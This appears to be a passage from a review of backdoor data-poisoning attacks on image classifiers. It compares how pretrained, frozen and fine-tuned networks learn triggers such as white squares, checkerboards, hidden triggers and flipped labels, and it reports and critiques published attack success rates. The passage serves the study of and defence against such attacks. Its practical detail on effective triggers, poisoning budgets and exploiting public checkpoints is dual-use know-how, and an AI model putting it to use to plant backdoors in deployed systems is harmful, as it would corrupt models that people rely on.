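In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) support the role of $s$. They proved for squared error that a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least, provided that the trigger overlaps little with the difference between the classes. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough along a direction in which the clean data do not vary at all. A network pretrained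 on 1,000 categories could plausibly have features that hardly vary across ten kinds of waste, and a trigger that changed one of them would be easy to exploit.

A stronger trigger during training can make the attack less effective. Flynn and colleagues kept the test trigger fixed and found that the ASR peaked at a moderate training strength and then fell. The illustration shows the same effect. With 100 poisoned photographs, a sticker that shifts the feature by 0.5 at test time scores 0.5 if the training squares caused the same shift, but only 0.24 if they caused a shift of 2. The head can fit the larger shift with a small weight, and that weight produces too low a score when the shift is smaller.

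The backdoor's success also depends on the developer's choice of head. In the illustration, a penalty of $\Lambda w^2$ raises the threshold to $mt^2>ns^2+\Lambda$, so regularization should make the backdoor harder to learn. Cinà and colleagues tested several kinds of head on frozen AlexNet features. They used 1,500 training images from two classes, such as airplanes and frogs, and poisoned 10% of them. Strongly regularized heads generally learned the backdoor more slowly, and some settings gave high clean accuracy while the backdoor mostly failed. Fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was larger or more visible.

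Granziol and Flynn found that more regularization tended to help the attack in their linear model when about 1% of the data was poisoned. Regularization shrinks the head's response to the trigger, but it can shrink the random variation in the head's output even more. A developer should probably test regularization before relying on it as a defense.

### Four networks pretrained on ImageNet

Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 poisoned networks and 60 clean ones, starting from AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet pretrained on ImageNet. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. The dirty-label attacks poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images, which is 250 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10.

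Most of the triggers were squares with sides 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, so the largest square covered only 0.64% of the image. The researchers varied the color and position of the square, trained for 20 epochs and repeated each experiment five times.

Training only the last layer of AlexNet gave an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 0%. The network was then unfrozen step by step, working back from the output, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the ASR rose sharply once the whole "classifier module" (AlexNet's three fully connected layers) was unfrozen. In the PyTorch version with ten classes, this module has about 55 million of the network's 57 million weights, while the last layer has only about 41,000.

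Even with the whole module trainable, AlexNet was hard to backdoor with small squares. On MNIST, white squares in a bottom corner gave an attack success rate of around 10% at the two smaller sizes, but up to 80% at the largest. This fits the idea that a larger trigger shifts the features more.

The other three networks learned the backdoor with their convolutional filters frozen. VGG-19 was usually the most vulnerable, especially on CIFAR-10. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, enlarging a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet-152's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. The results also depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, squares worked in the middle of the image but mostly failed in the corners.

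Abad and colleagues also tried two subtler triggers that cover the whole image. SSBA adds a faint pattern specific to each image, and WaNet bends the image slightly. With 2% of the data poisoned, the highest ASRs were 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for the squares. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. An attacker who can poison only a small share of the data would therefore do better with a visible square, at least in this kind of training.

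### The role of batch normalization

Abad and colleagues froze every pretrained layer only in their first AlexNet experiment. In VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, they trained the batch-normalization layers, which AlexNet lacks, as well as the head.

A batch-normalization layer rescales the output of each filter:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $x$ is the filter's output, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its mean and variance over the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$. Each filter has one of each, so ResNet-152 has about 151,000 of these weights in total, more than seven times as many as a ten-class head.

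Training batch normalization's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ could help a network learn a backdoor without any new filters. Suppose a frozen filter's normalized output is between 0 and 1 on clean photographs and 3 when the trigger, a white square, is present. The next step in the network usually replaces negative numbers with zero. If training lowers $\beta$ by 1.5, the output becomes 0 for every clean photograph and 1.5 for every triggered one, so a filter that used to respond to many things now responds only to the square. Changing $\gamma$ alone would not have this effect, because it multiplies the trigger's effect and the ordinary variation by the same factor.

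This may explain part of the difference between AlexNet and the other networks, but Abad and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would be to retrain the same VGG-19 with its batch-normalization layers fixed and compare the ASRs. Abad and colleagues are not sure of the reason for the difference, but they suggest that larger networks have more capacity to learn a backdoor. They also point to AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off some values during training and are placed differently in VGG.

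In PyTorch, a batch-normalization layer keeps updating its running averages of the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ during training, even if its scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are frozen. To keep the features fixed, developers also have to switch these layers to evaluation mode.

### Do these results apply to training from scratch?

Abad and colleagues' experiments do not establish their first listed finding, that "the backdoor attack is easier when training from scratch." They state that they target only transfer learning, and every network in their main experiments started from pretrained weights. They appear to have extrapolated the finding from AlexNet, where the attack worked better with more trainable layers.

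Unfreezing a layer lets its weights change but does not reset them to random values, so unfreezing every layer of AlexNet would have been full fine-tuning rather than training from scratch. The AlexNet experiment therefore compares different numbers of trainable layers but does not test the effect of different starting weights.

Their account of AlexNet is also inconsistent. They say in one place that they froze all of its convolutional layers, and in another that they had to unfreeze a few to make the backdoor more effective on TinyImageNet. With those layers unfrozen, clean accuracy was only 22%, compared with about 46% when they stayed frozen. Training had evidently damaged useful pretrained features, so AlexNet's ASR on TinyImageNet is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a network that a developer would install.

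In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained one face-recognition network, DeepID, from scratch and retrained only the last layer of another, VGG-Face. They chose the second setup to represent a defender with a large supply of clean outside data. But the two networks have different architectures, so a difference in attack success rate would not isolate the effect of the training method.

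### An attack designed for frozen layers

More trainable layers can also weaken an attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes a clean-label attack designed for a known set of pretrained layers. The attacker slightly adjusts the pixels of a target-class photograph until the pretrained layers give it almost the same features as a triggered photograph of another class. In the recycling example, the altered photograph would look like paper and be labelled "paper", but its features would resemble those of a battery with a white square. A head that learns to classify such features as paper will tend to misclassify real batteries with the square, even though the square never appears in the training data.

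The researchers trained AlexNet to distinguish between two ImageNet classes, using 800 clean images of each and 100 poisoned images, and repeated this for ten random pairs of classes. The trigger was a 30 × 30 pixel patch placed at random in an image 224 pixels wide. They reported the accuracy on triggered images. With two classes, every error is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate is 100% minus this accuracy.

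One experiment tested the effect of retraining more layers, using poisoned images designed around the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The attack success rate was 49.6% when the victim trained only the final layer and 35.4% when the victim trained all three fully connected layers from random values. Clean accuracy was 98% in both cases. Retraining all three layers changed the features deeper in the network, and the poisoned images probably matched the new features less well.

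The 14-point drop is uncertain because the ASR varied greatly between pairs of classes. If the reported spreads of 16 and 18 points are standard deviations over the ten pairs, a 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2 to 30 points. Comparing the two results pair by pair might narrow this interval.

Abad and colleagues found the opposite with AlexNet, but they used a different attack. Their poisoned images had a visible square and false labels, so extra trainable layers let the network learn to detect the square more reliably. The hidden-trigger attack depends on particular existing features, which retraining can change. Freezing more layers can therefore make a network safer or less safe, depending on the attack.

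### Why frozen AlexNet failed in one study and not in the other

Saha and colleagues also tested an ordinary attack with visible triggers and false labels on the same frozen AlexNet, training only the last layer. Its ASR was much higher than the near-zero ASR in the other study.

| Poisoned images | Share of the dataset | ASR, visible trigger and false labels | ASR, hidden trigger and true labels |
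|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 6% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 11% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 20% | 77.7% | 78.6% |

The hidden-trigger attack in this table used poisoned images that matched the features fed directly into the last layer. This may be why its ASR with 100 images is higher than the 49.6% in the test of retrained layers.

Three differences between the studies probably explain much of the contrast. Saha and colleagues poisoned at least 3% of the data, while Abad and colleagues poisoned at most 2%. Saha and colleagues' patch covered 1.8% of the image, nearly three times as much as the largest square in the other study. Their attack also had to move images from only one class into another, instead of from every class in the dataset. When they trained a head for 20 classes with 400 hidden-trigger images, the ASR was 69% for an attack on a single source class but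 31% for an attack on all the others.

Under the feature-shift model, the poisoning rate alone could make a large difference, because with $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned images the trigger has to shift a feature by more than $\sqrt{n/m}$ times its ordinary spread. This threshold is 7 times the spread at a poisoning rate of 2% and 14 times at 0.5%, but only twice the spread with 400 poisoned images beside 1,600 clean ones. The near-zero result for AlexNet therefore applies to small square triggers and low poisoning rates, and does not prove that its frozen features block backdoors in general.

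### Altered labels on a frozen transformer

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tested the same attack on networks trained from scratch and on a pretrained network with a new head. The attacker can change labels but not images, like a dishonest worker on a labeling platform, so none of the training images contains the trigger.

In the FLIP method, the attacker first trains a network on ordinary poisoned data, with triggers in the images, and records how its weights change. The attacker then uses a program to search for false labels that would make clean images change the weights in nearly the same way, and alters the labels that score highest in this search. In the main test of FLIP, the attacker tries to make a network classify trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covers the picture.

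The researchers tested labels designed with a ResNet-32 on several other networks. Three of the four networks in the table started from random weights. The fourth was a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another instead of using convolutional filters. It was pretrained on ImageNet, and the victim trained only its new head.

| Altered labels | ResNet-32 from scratch | ResNet-18 from scratch | VGG-19 from scratch | Frozen transformer with a new head |
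|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 54.9% | 36.0% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 60.0% | 23.1% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 31.1% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 63.0% | 40.2% |

The frozen transformer had the lowest ASR at every budget. By interpolation, an ASR of 50% requires about 280 altered labels on ResNet-32, about 420 on ResNet-18 and about 1,080 on VGG-19. The transformer did not reach 50% even with 1,500 altered labels, which is 3% of CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy at that budget was 94%, so the low ASR did not come from a failure to learn the task.

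This is consistent with frozen layers offering some protection, but the comparison changes the architecture, the starting weights and the trainable layers at once. Architecture alone can have a larger effect. With 500 altered labels, the attack success rate was 64 points lower on VGG-19 than on ResNet-32, although both networks started from random weights. The transformer was only 9 points below VGG-19.

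The mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's does not fully explain the transformer's low ASR. When Jha and colleagues designed the labels with VGG-19 instead of the ResNet-32, 1,500 labels gave an ASR of 69.5% on VGG-19 and 30.7% on the transformer. The labels designed with the ResNet-32 had worked better on the transformer, though neither network resembles it.

The result may also not hold for the white square. With no triggered images in the training data, the head has to learn the backdoor from ordinary trucks whose features resemble the effect of the wave pattern. Frozen features that give a weak signal here could still respond strongly to a visible patch. VGG-19 was the hardest of the three networks to backdoor when trained from scratch with altered labels, but it was usually the easiest of the four that Abad and colleagues tested with pretrained weights and visible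 squares.

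## Fine-tuning all layers of a pretrained network

Full fine-tuning can change every filter, so the network no longer depends on its existing features to detect the white square. If clean pretrained weights still protect the network, the reason must be where training starts or how little the weights move.

### The Checkerboard attack on ImageNet photographs

In one of the closest comparisons, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned all layers of three pretrained networks, using the same dataset, trigger and number of poisoned images.

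Their trigger covers the whole picture with a faint checkerboard. It makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, and always in the opposite direction to the pixels beside, above and below it:

$$T_\alpha(x)=\operatorname{clip}(x+\alpha g,\,0,\,1),\qquad g_{u,v}=(-1)^{u+v}$$

Here $x$ is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $u$ and $v$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger, which was 16/255 in the ImageNet experiments. The clip operation keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

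The pattern follows from an idea that also appeared in the frozen-feature model: a trigger stands out most if it shifts images in a direction in which ordinary images hardly vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values in clean images, the best pattern $\delta$ of limited strength maximizes $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness. Under a simple model of this assumption, the attacker has to maximize

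$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighboring pixels, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Both sums are largest when every pixel changes by the full amount and all its neighbors change in the opposite direction, which gives the checkerboard. The attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor any training images to design this trigger, and so does not tailor it to either training method.

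In this clean-label attack, the attacker added the checkerboard to 520 photographs of the target class without changing their labels. The dataset had 129,395 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, so the altered photographs were only 0.4% of the dataset. However, they were 40% of the target class, far more than a single website would likely supply.

| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | ASR, same trigger strength as in training | ASR, trigger 1.5 times as strong |
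|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Random | 69.94% | 83.76% | 98.14% |
| ResNet-50 | Pretrained | 80.85% | 82.13% | 96.93% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Pretrained | 83.19% | 84.51% | 97.68% |
| Swin-T | Pretrained | 80.98% | 79.21% | 91.56% |

ConvNeXt-S is a newer convolutional network, and Swin-T is a vision transformer. Each figure is an average over five training runs. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data assigned 0.01% of triggered images to the target class, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the poisoned ResNet-18's 83.76%.

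Clean pretrained weights did not prevent the backdoor. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 was 11 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but its attack success rate was less than two points lower.

### How much the near-equal results show

All four networks trained for 100 epochs on images 224 pixels wide, so each had 520 × 100 = 52,000 exposures to poisoned images. A ceiling effect does not explain the agreement at the original trigger strength, because the ASR was still sensitive to the number of poisoned images. With 460 instead of 520, the ASR of the ResNet-18 trained from scratch was only 59%.

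Because the ASR is this sensitive to the number of poisoned photographs, even a small difference between the two training setups should be visible. Suppose the fine-tuned ResNet-50 needed 10% more poisoned photographs than the ResNet-18 to reach any given ASR. With 520 photographs, it would then have the same ASR as the ResNet-18 with about 473. If the ASR rises roughly linearly between 460 and 520 photographs, that would be about 64%, well below the 82% that Yang and colleagues measured. The two setups therefore probably need nearly the same number of poisoned photographs, at least for this trigger and target class.

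But the setups also differ in architecture, optimizer and learning rate, and the smaller batches gave the pretrained networks about four times as many weight updates. The effects of these differences could cancel out. When Cinà and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, the attack worked far more often on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18. If ResNet-50 also learns the checkerboard more easily, pretraining may have given it some protection that doesn't show in the comparison. Training a ResNet-50 from random weights on the same images would help test this.

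Yang and colleagues also trained six networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and a weaker checkerboard, and the results give an idea of how much architecture can matter.

| Network trained from scratch | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| CCT (transformer) | 88.4% | 50.2% |
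| ViT-Small (transformer) | 83.8% | 35.8% |

The ASRs of the four convolutional networks differ by about 10 points, and those of the transformers are much lower. Yang and colleagues note that the networks that learned the ordinary task better also tended to learn the backdoor better. On ImageNet, the pretrained ResNet-50 was much more accurate than the ResNet-18, but its ASR was no higher. This is weak evidence that pretraining protects against the backdoor, because a trend across architectures on CIFAR-10 is a poor basis for predicting the effect of pretraining on ImageNet.

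The effect of architecture depends on the trigger, so it would be hard to correct for with a fixed number. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, compares a variant of ResNet-18, a VGG-19 and a small ConvNeXt. A blended pattern had a similar ASR on all three, while the BadNets patch worked especially well on VGG-19.

The ASR also depends on the target class. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch with ten different target classes, the ASR ranged from 79% to 88%. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks with only one target class, so the ranking of the four networks could easily change with another.

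Finally, the 100 classes come from the same ImageNet collection used for pretraining, so the pretrained networks had almost certainly trained on clean copies of the photographs that the attacker later altered. In one respect this should make a clean-label attack harder, because features that already identify the target class leave less error for the trigger to remove, but the backdoor still formed. A waste-sorting company would fine-tune the network on new categories, and this experiment does not show whether that would help or hinder an attacker.

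### Changing only the starting weights

In a smaller experiment, pretrained weights did seem to protect the network. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) describes two models trained on the same copy of CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the dataset). One model started from random weights and the other from weights learned on clean ImageNet data. The pretrained model was much less likely to learn the backdoor, especially during the first 100,000 weight updates.

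The emphasis on early training suggests that part of the effect may have been a delay in forming the backdoor. A long enough delay could still matter in practice, since an ordinary training run may end before the backdoor forms. For example, training from scratch on CIFAR-10 took only about 78,000 updates in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues.

However, the experiment used semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training images have labels and the network predicts labels for the rest. A pretrained network's predictions are probably more accurate from the start, which could weaken an attack that relies on wrong predictions. In the recycling example, the contributor supplies the false label "paper" with each photograph, so better predictions would not remove it.

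*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) also reports that a pretrained ConvNeXt was more resistant to backdoors than the same network trained from scratch, mainly when the attacker had very few images. However, the pretrained network may not have had all its layers fine-tuned, because its training followed the procedure of Saha and colleagues, who trained only the last layer in their main experiments.

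Further evidence comes from *unlearnable examples*, an attack that uses no trigger. It adds faint noise to training images that makes them very easy to fit. A network can reduce its error by relying on the noise, so it learns little that works on clean images. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) compares randomly initialized and pretrained networks under this attack, with all layers trainable in both. The randomly initialized network was much more vulnerable. Freezing the pretrained layers also gave strong protection.

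The noise in unlearnable examples resembles a backdoor trigger in that both give the network a shortcut. Unlearnable examples fail if the network keeps using natural features, which pretrained weights already provide, but a backdoor can work alongside those features. The network can recognize batteries and still learn to classify images with a white square as paper. Resistance to unlearnable examples is therefore only indirect evidence of resistance to backdoors.

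These experiments could be compatible with Yang and colleagues' results. A pretrained network might learn a backdoor more slowly, or need more poisoned images to learn it, without this making much difference once the attacker has hundreds of images and the victim trains for 100 epochs.

### Earlier results with ImageNet weights

Researchers had shown years earlier that networks with pretrained weights can learn backdoors from poisoned task data. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions of ResNet-50, NASNet (a network designed by automated search) and the smaller NASNet-Mobile on photographs of five kinds of flowers and on CIFAR-10. The attack was dirty-label, and the poison made up 10% of the target class. That was roughly 50 images for the flowers and 300 for CIFAR-10, after they set some data aside for testing and later retraining.

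They tried four triggers: a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, a faint wave pattern, and a "low-variance" pattern built from directions in which the dataset varies little. The square was 22 pixels wide and covered about 1% of a flower photograph. The table gives the ASR after training on the poisoned data and again after further training on a smaller clean dataset.

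| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Wave | Low-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% → 8% | 64% → 9% | 24% → 6% | 26% → 5% |
| Flowers, NASNet | 65% → 18% | 58% → 14% | 18% → 6% | 6% → 4% |
| Flowers, NASNet-Mobile | 33% → 5% | 15% → 5% | 14% → 6% | 12% → 6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% → 4% | 61% → 4% | 90% → 6% | 55% → 5% |
| CIFAR-10, NASNet | 74% → 9% | 53% → 8% | 63% → 8% | 6% → 2% |
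| CIFAR-10, NASNet-Mobile | 67% → 5% | 43% → 3% | 79% → 8% | 16% → 5% |

Ten of the 24 combinations had an ASR above 60% before the clean training. Fine-tuning was also short, because Truong and colleagues stopped when accuracy had not improved for five epochs. For ResNet-50, this took about 15 epochs on average. On the flowers, 50 images and 15 epochs amount to about 750 exposures, yet the fixed square reached an ASR of 75%. So the recycling company could not rely on short fine-tuning to keep out a backdoor from 50 doctored photographs.

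All the networks started from pretrained weights, so these figures do not show whether pretraining raised or lowered the attack success rate. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 70% to 74%, so its results may not represent a well-trained network.

The low-variance pattern was often the weakest trigger. This seems to conflict with the theory that triggers work best along directions in which clean data vary little. Variation in the pixels may differ from variation in the features, because pretrained filters may hardly respond to a pattern that rarely occurs in photographs. But the checkerboard is also rare in photographs, and it worked on all three pretrained networks in the newer experiments. Those networks trained for much longer, which might have given their filters time to adapt.

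Truong and colleagues also varied which classes the poisoned images came from while keeping the number of images the same. On CIFAR-10 with the wave trigger, ResNet-50 had an average ASR of 58% when all the poisoned images came from one class, but 97% when they came from all the classes except the target. This is another reason to give both networks in a comparison the same poisoned images.

The choice of training loss also affected ASR. Truong and colleagues added a loss term that depends on how closely the features of images from the same class cluster together. On the flowers, it reduced ResNet-50's average ASR from 82% to 51%, while clean accuracy fell only marginally. Both versions started from the same ImageNet weights. The added term could not have changed frozen features, so its effect shows that the layers before the head were trainable.

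Later training on clean data usually removed most of the backdoor within a few epochs, with little effect on clean accuracy. However, NASNet retained an ASR of 18% for the fixed square on the flowers, and retraining was less reliable against whole-image triggers strong enough for a person to notice. A company with a trusted set of photographs might therefore benefit from training on them last. Clean pretraining may not give the same protection, because the poisoned data then comes last and no later training counteracts it.

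### Real objects as triggers

Digital squares and waves may be easier for a network to learn than a real object photographed from different angles. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested physical triggers such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana on pretrained face-recognition networks. The researchers photographed ten volunteers with and without the objects, then retrained the last two layers of each network. Retraining only these layers is closer to frozen-feature training than to full fine-tuning.

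With 25% of the training data poisoned, VGG16 had an ASR of at least 98% for six of the seven objects. A clean VGG16 had an ASR of 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten people. In a smaller test, a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet classified nine kinds of objects, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. Its ASR was above 90% once 10% of the data was poisoned. That sticker is much like the white one on the conveyor belt, but poisoning 10% of the recycling company's dataset would take 1,000 photographs rather than 50.

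The researchers also tried several learning rates and found that the rates that let a network learn the clean task also let it learn the backdoor. A developer could not have blocked these attacks by choosing a lower rate that still gave good accuracy. The result might differ with a small budget, because 25% is enough to bring most of these triggers close to 100%.

Earrings were the exception, with an ASR of 69% on VGG16, apparently because of their position. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR rose to 99%, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, it fell from 99% to 81%. Networks pretrained on faces respond mainly to the face, so they may give too little weight to a trigger at the edge of the picture. Full fine-tuning could let them learn to use the ears, but the researchers did not test it in this experiment.

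### Attackers who change the training code

One ImageNet comparison uses the same architecture for training from scratch and fine-tuning, but the attacker slips malicious code into the training program rather than poisoning a dataset. During training, the code makes copies of the images with the trigger added and adds the loss on these copies to the ordinary loss. It automatically adjusts the weight of each loss so that the network learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

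With a nine-pixel trigger and "hen" as the target class, this attack raised ResNet-18's ASR from 0% to 99% in both full training and fine-tuning. Clean accuracy stayed at 65.3% after full training and 69.1% after fine-tuning. The equal ASRs do not establish that the two methods need the same number of poisoned images, because both are close to 100% and the code can produce new triggered copies throughout training, so there is no fixed number of poisoned images to compare.

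The full training run is also weak evidence about starting from random weights. To save computing time, the malicious code didn't begin adding the backdoor until the loss had fallen below 2, which happened after about 60 of the 90 epochs. By then the network could recognize many of the objects. In both cases, the attacker added a backdoor to a network that had already learned much of the ordinary task.

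The fine-tuning result still shows how little training a backdoor can require. The victim fine-tuned for only five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and even a single-pixel trigger reached 99%. Small weight changes are evidently enough to create a backdoor. If a low learning rate protects a fine-tuned network from poisoned data, it probably does so by increasing the number of poisoned images the attacker needs, rather than by making the backdoor impossible to learn.

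## Attackers who know the pretrained weights

The contributor who pastes a white square into photographs does not need to know anything about the company's network, and neither does an attacker who adds a faint checkerboard. Other attackers use a particular network's weights to calculate how to change each image. If the victim starts from a public checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights that anyone can download, these attackers can get the exact starting weights. If the victim also freezes the pretrained layers, they can calculate the features that the head will receive for every poisoned image. With full fine-tuning, they know the starting weights but not how the features will change during training.

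If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no known weights to start from. Two networks with the same architecture and data learn different features if their seeds differ, so the attacker has to design the images using a substitute network. Some researchers call this a *gray-box* attack if the attacker knows the victim's architecture, and a *black-box* attack if the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights.

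### Two backdoor attacks in the benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark included victims trained from scratch and victims that started from a pretrained network. For the second kind, they pretrained a ResNet-18, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2 (a small network for phones) on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They then froze the pretrained layers and trained a new head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker had a copy of the pretrained ResNet-18. The victim used that same network in the white-box test and one of the other two in the black-box test.

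The victims who trained from scratch used the same three architectures and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. The poison therefore remained 1% of the dataset, but the number of exposures to it changed. Each architecture had 100 trials. A trial succeeded if the newly trained network assigned one randomly chosen image with the trigger to the attacker's class.

Both backdoor attacks in the benchmark keep the true labels. The clean-label backdoor distorts target-class images and adds a patch to them. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues alters target-class images so that their features resemble those of images with the trigger.

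| Attack and dataset | Frozen layers, white-box | Frozen layers, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor, TinyImageNet | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, TinyImageNet | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The TinyImageNet tests allowed the attacker to poison 250 images in both settings, equivalent to half of a 500-image class. The pretrained models had been trained on 100 of the dataset's 200 classes, then had a head trained on the other 100. Those classes have 50,000 images, so the poisoning rate was 0.5%. The models trained from scratch used all 100,000 images, so their rate was 0.25%.

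All eight rates for pretrained networks in the table are higher than the corresponding rates for networks trained from scratch. Someone who read only this table might conclude that pretrained networks are several times as easy to backdoor.

### Whether the gaps are real

The gaps on CIFAR-10 range from 4 to 7.3 percentage points. In the appendix, the average rates for training from scratch have standard errors of 5 points, because Schwarzschild and colleagues use a cautious formula when there are very few successes. That error alone makes the 95% interval for a difference extend about 10 points each way, so chance could explain any of these gaps. The TinyImageNet gaps are at most 3 points, and the standard error for training from scratch is 10 points because there were only 25 trials. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail in all 25 trials almost half the time.

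The cautious formula can miss a real difference, however, so comparing the counts for matching architectures is a more sensitive test. On ResNet-18, the white-box clean-label backdoor succeeded in 5 of 100 trials with frozen layers and 0 of 100 from scratch. If the true rates were equal, a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 10 trials with frozen layers and 0 from scratch, a split that would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. On the two black-box architectures combined, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 13 of 200 trials with frozen layers and 3 of 200 from scratch, and the hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 19 and 5. Both of these splits would also rarely occur by chance.

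The published figures also contain some inconsistencies. The hidden-trigger rates from scratch were 0%, 4% and 1% on the three architectures, which average 1.67%, not the published 2.67%. The appendix gives lower rates for the pretrained networks than the main results do, with 3.0% and 3.5% for the clean-label backdoor and 2.0% and 4.0% for the hidden-trigger attack. These lower rates match an earlier version of the paper, so they are probably leftovers. The online leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain has the higher figures. If the lower rates were correct, the gaps would be too small to distinguish from chance.

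Even if the gaps are real, ordinary classification errors may explain them, rather than a backdoor. The pretrained networks had learned CIFAR-10 from only 2,500 images, and clean versions misclassified 20% to 25% of test images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the full dataset misclassified about 5%. These errors alone could produce an attack success in 2% to 3% of trials on the pretrained networks, compared with about 0.6% on the ResNet-18. The patch also covers part of the picture, which probably causes more errors.

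*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reused the benchmark's poisoned images on more networks, and the results fit this explanation. The hidden-trigger attack did best on VGG11, at 14%, although the attacker had designed the images around a ResNet-18. VGG11 was also the least accurate of the benchmark's three pretrained networks.

Adding more poison is another way to check for a backdoor. Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images from 25 to 250, the size of a whole class in the small dataset. The white-box clean-label backdoor then succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden-trigger attack in 10%, so the extra poison had no visible benefit. The same increase raised the success rate of Feature Collision, a triggerless attack, from 22% to 93%. The two backdoor attacks probably failed almost completely in both settings, so the benchmark can't show which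 kind of victim is easier to backdoor.

One reason for the failure is that the benchmark let attackers change each pixel of a training image by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The limit also applied to the patch, so the patch in the clean-label backdoor had to be nearly invisible during training. These low rates therefore don't apply to a plainly visible white square.

The earlier version of the benchmark also tested full fine-tuning, again with 25 poisoned images out of 2,500. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 3% of white-box trials and 1.5% of black-box trials. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 3% of white-box trials and 4% of black-box trials. These rates are about as low as those for training from scratch.

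### Bullseye Polytope and the value of exact weights

The benchmark is more informative about triggerless attacks on a single chosen image, some of which worked very well.

| Triggerless attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
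| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

In Bullseye Polytope, the attacker slightly changes several images of one class until the average of their features is close to the features of the chosen image. A head that learns to classify the poisoned images correctly will tend to put the chosen image in the same class. The attack depends on the victim's network producing nearly the same features as the attacker's, which it will if both use the same frozen public weights.

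On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's weights and in 8.5% when the victim used a different network. The standard errors are 3.6 and 2.0 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried the same poisoned images on another pretrained ResNet-18 with different weights, the success rate was 10%. Knowing the architecture therefore hardly helped, and nearly all of the attacker's advantage came from knowing the exact weights.

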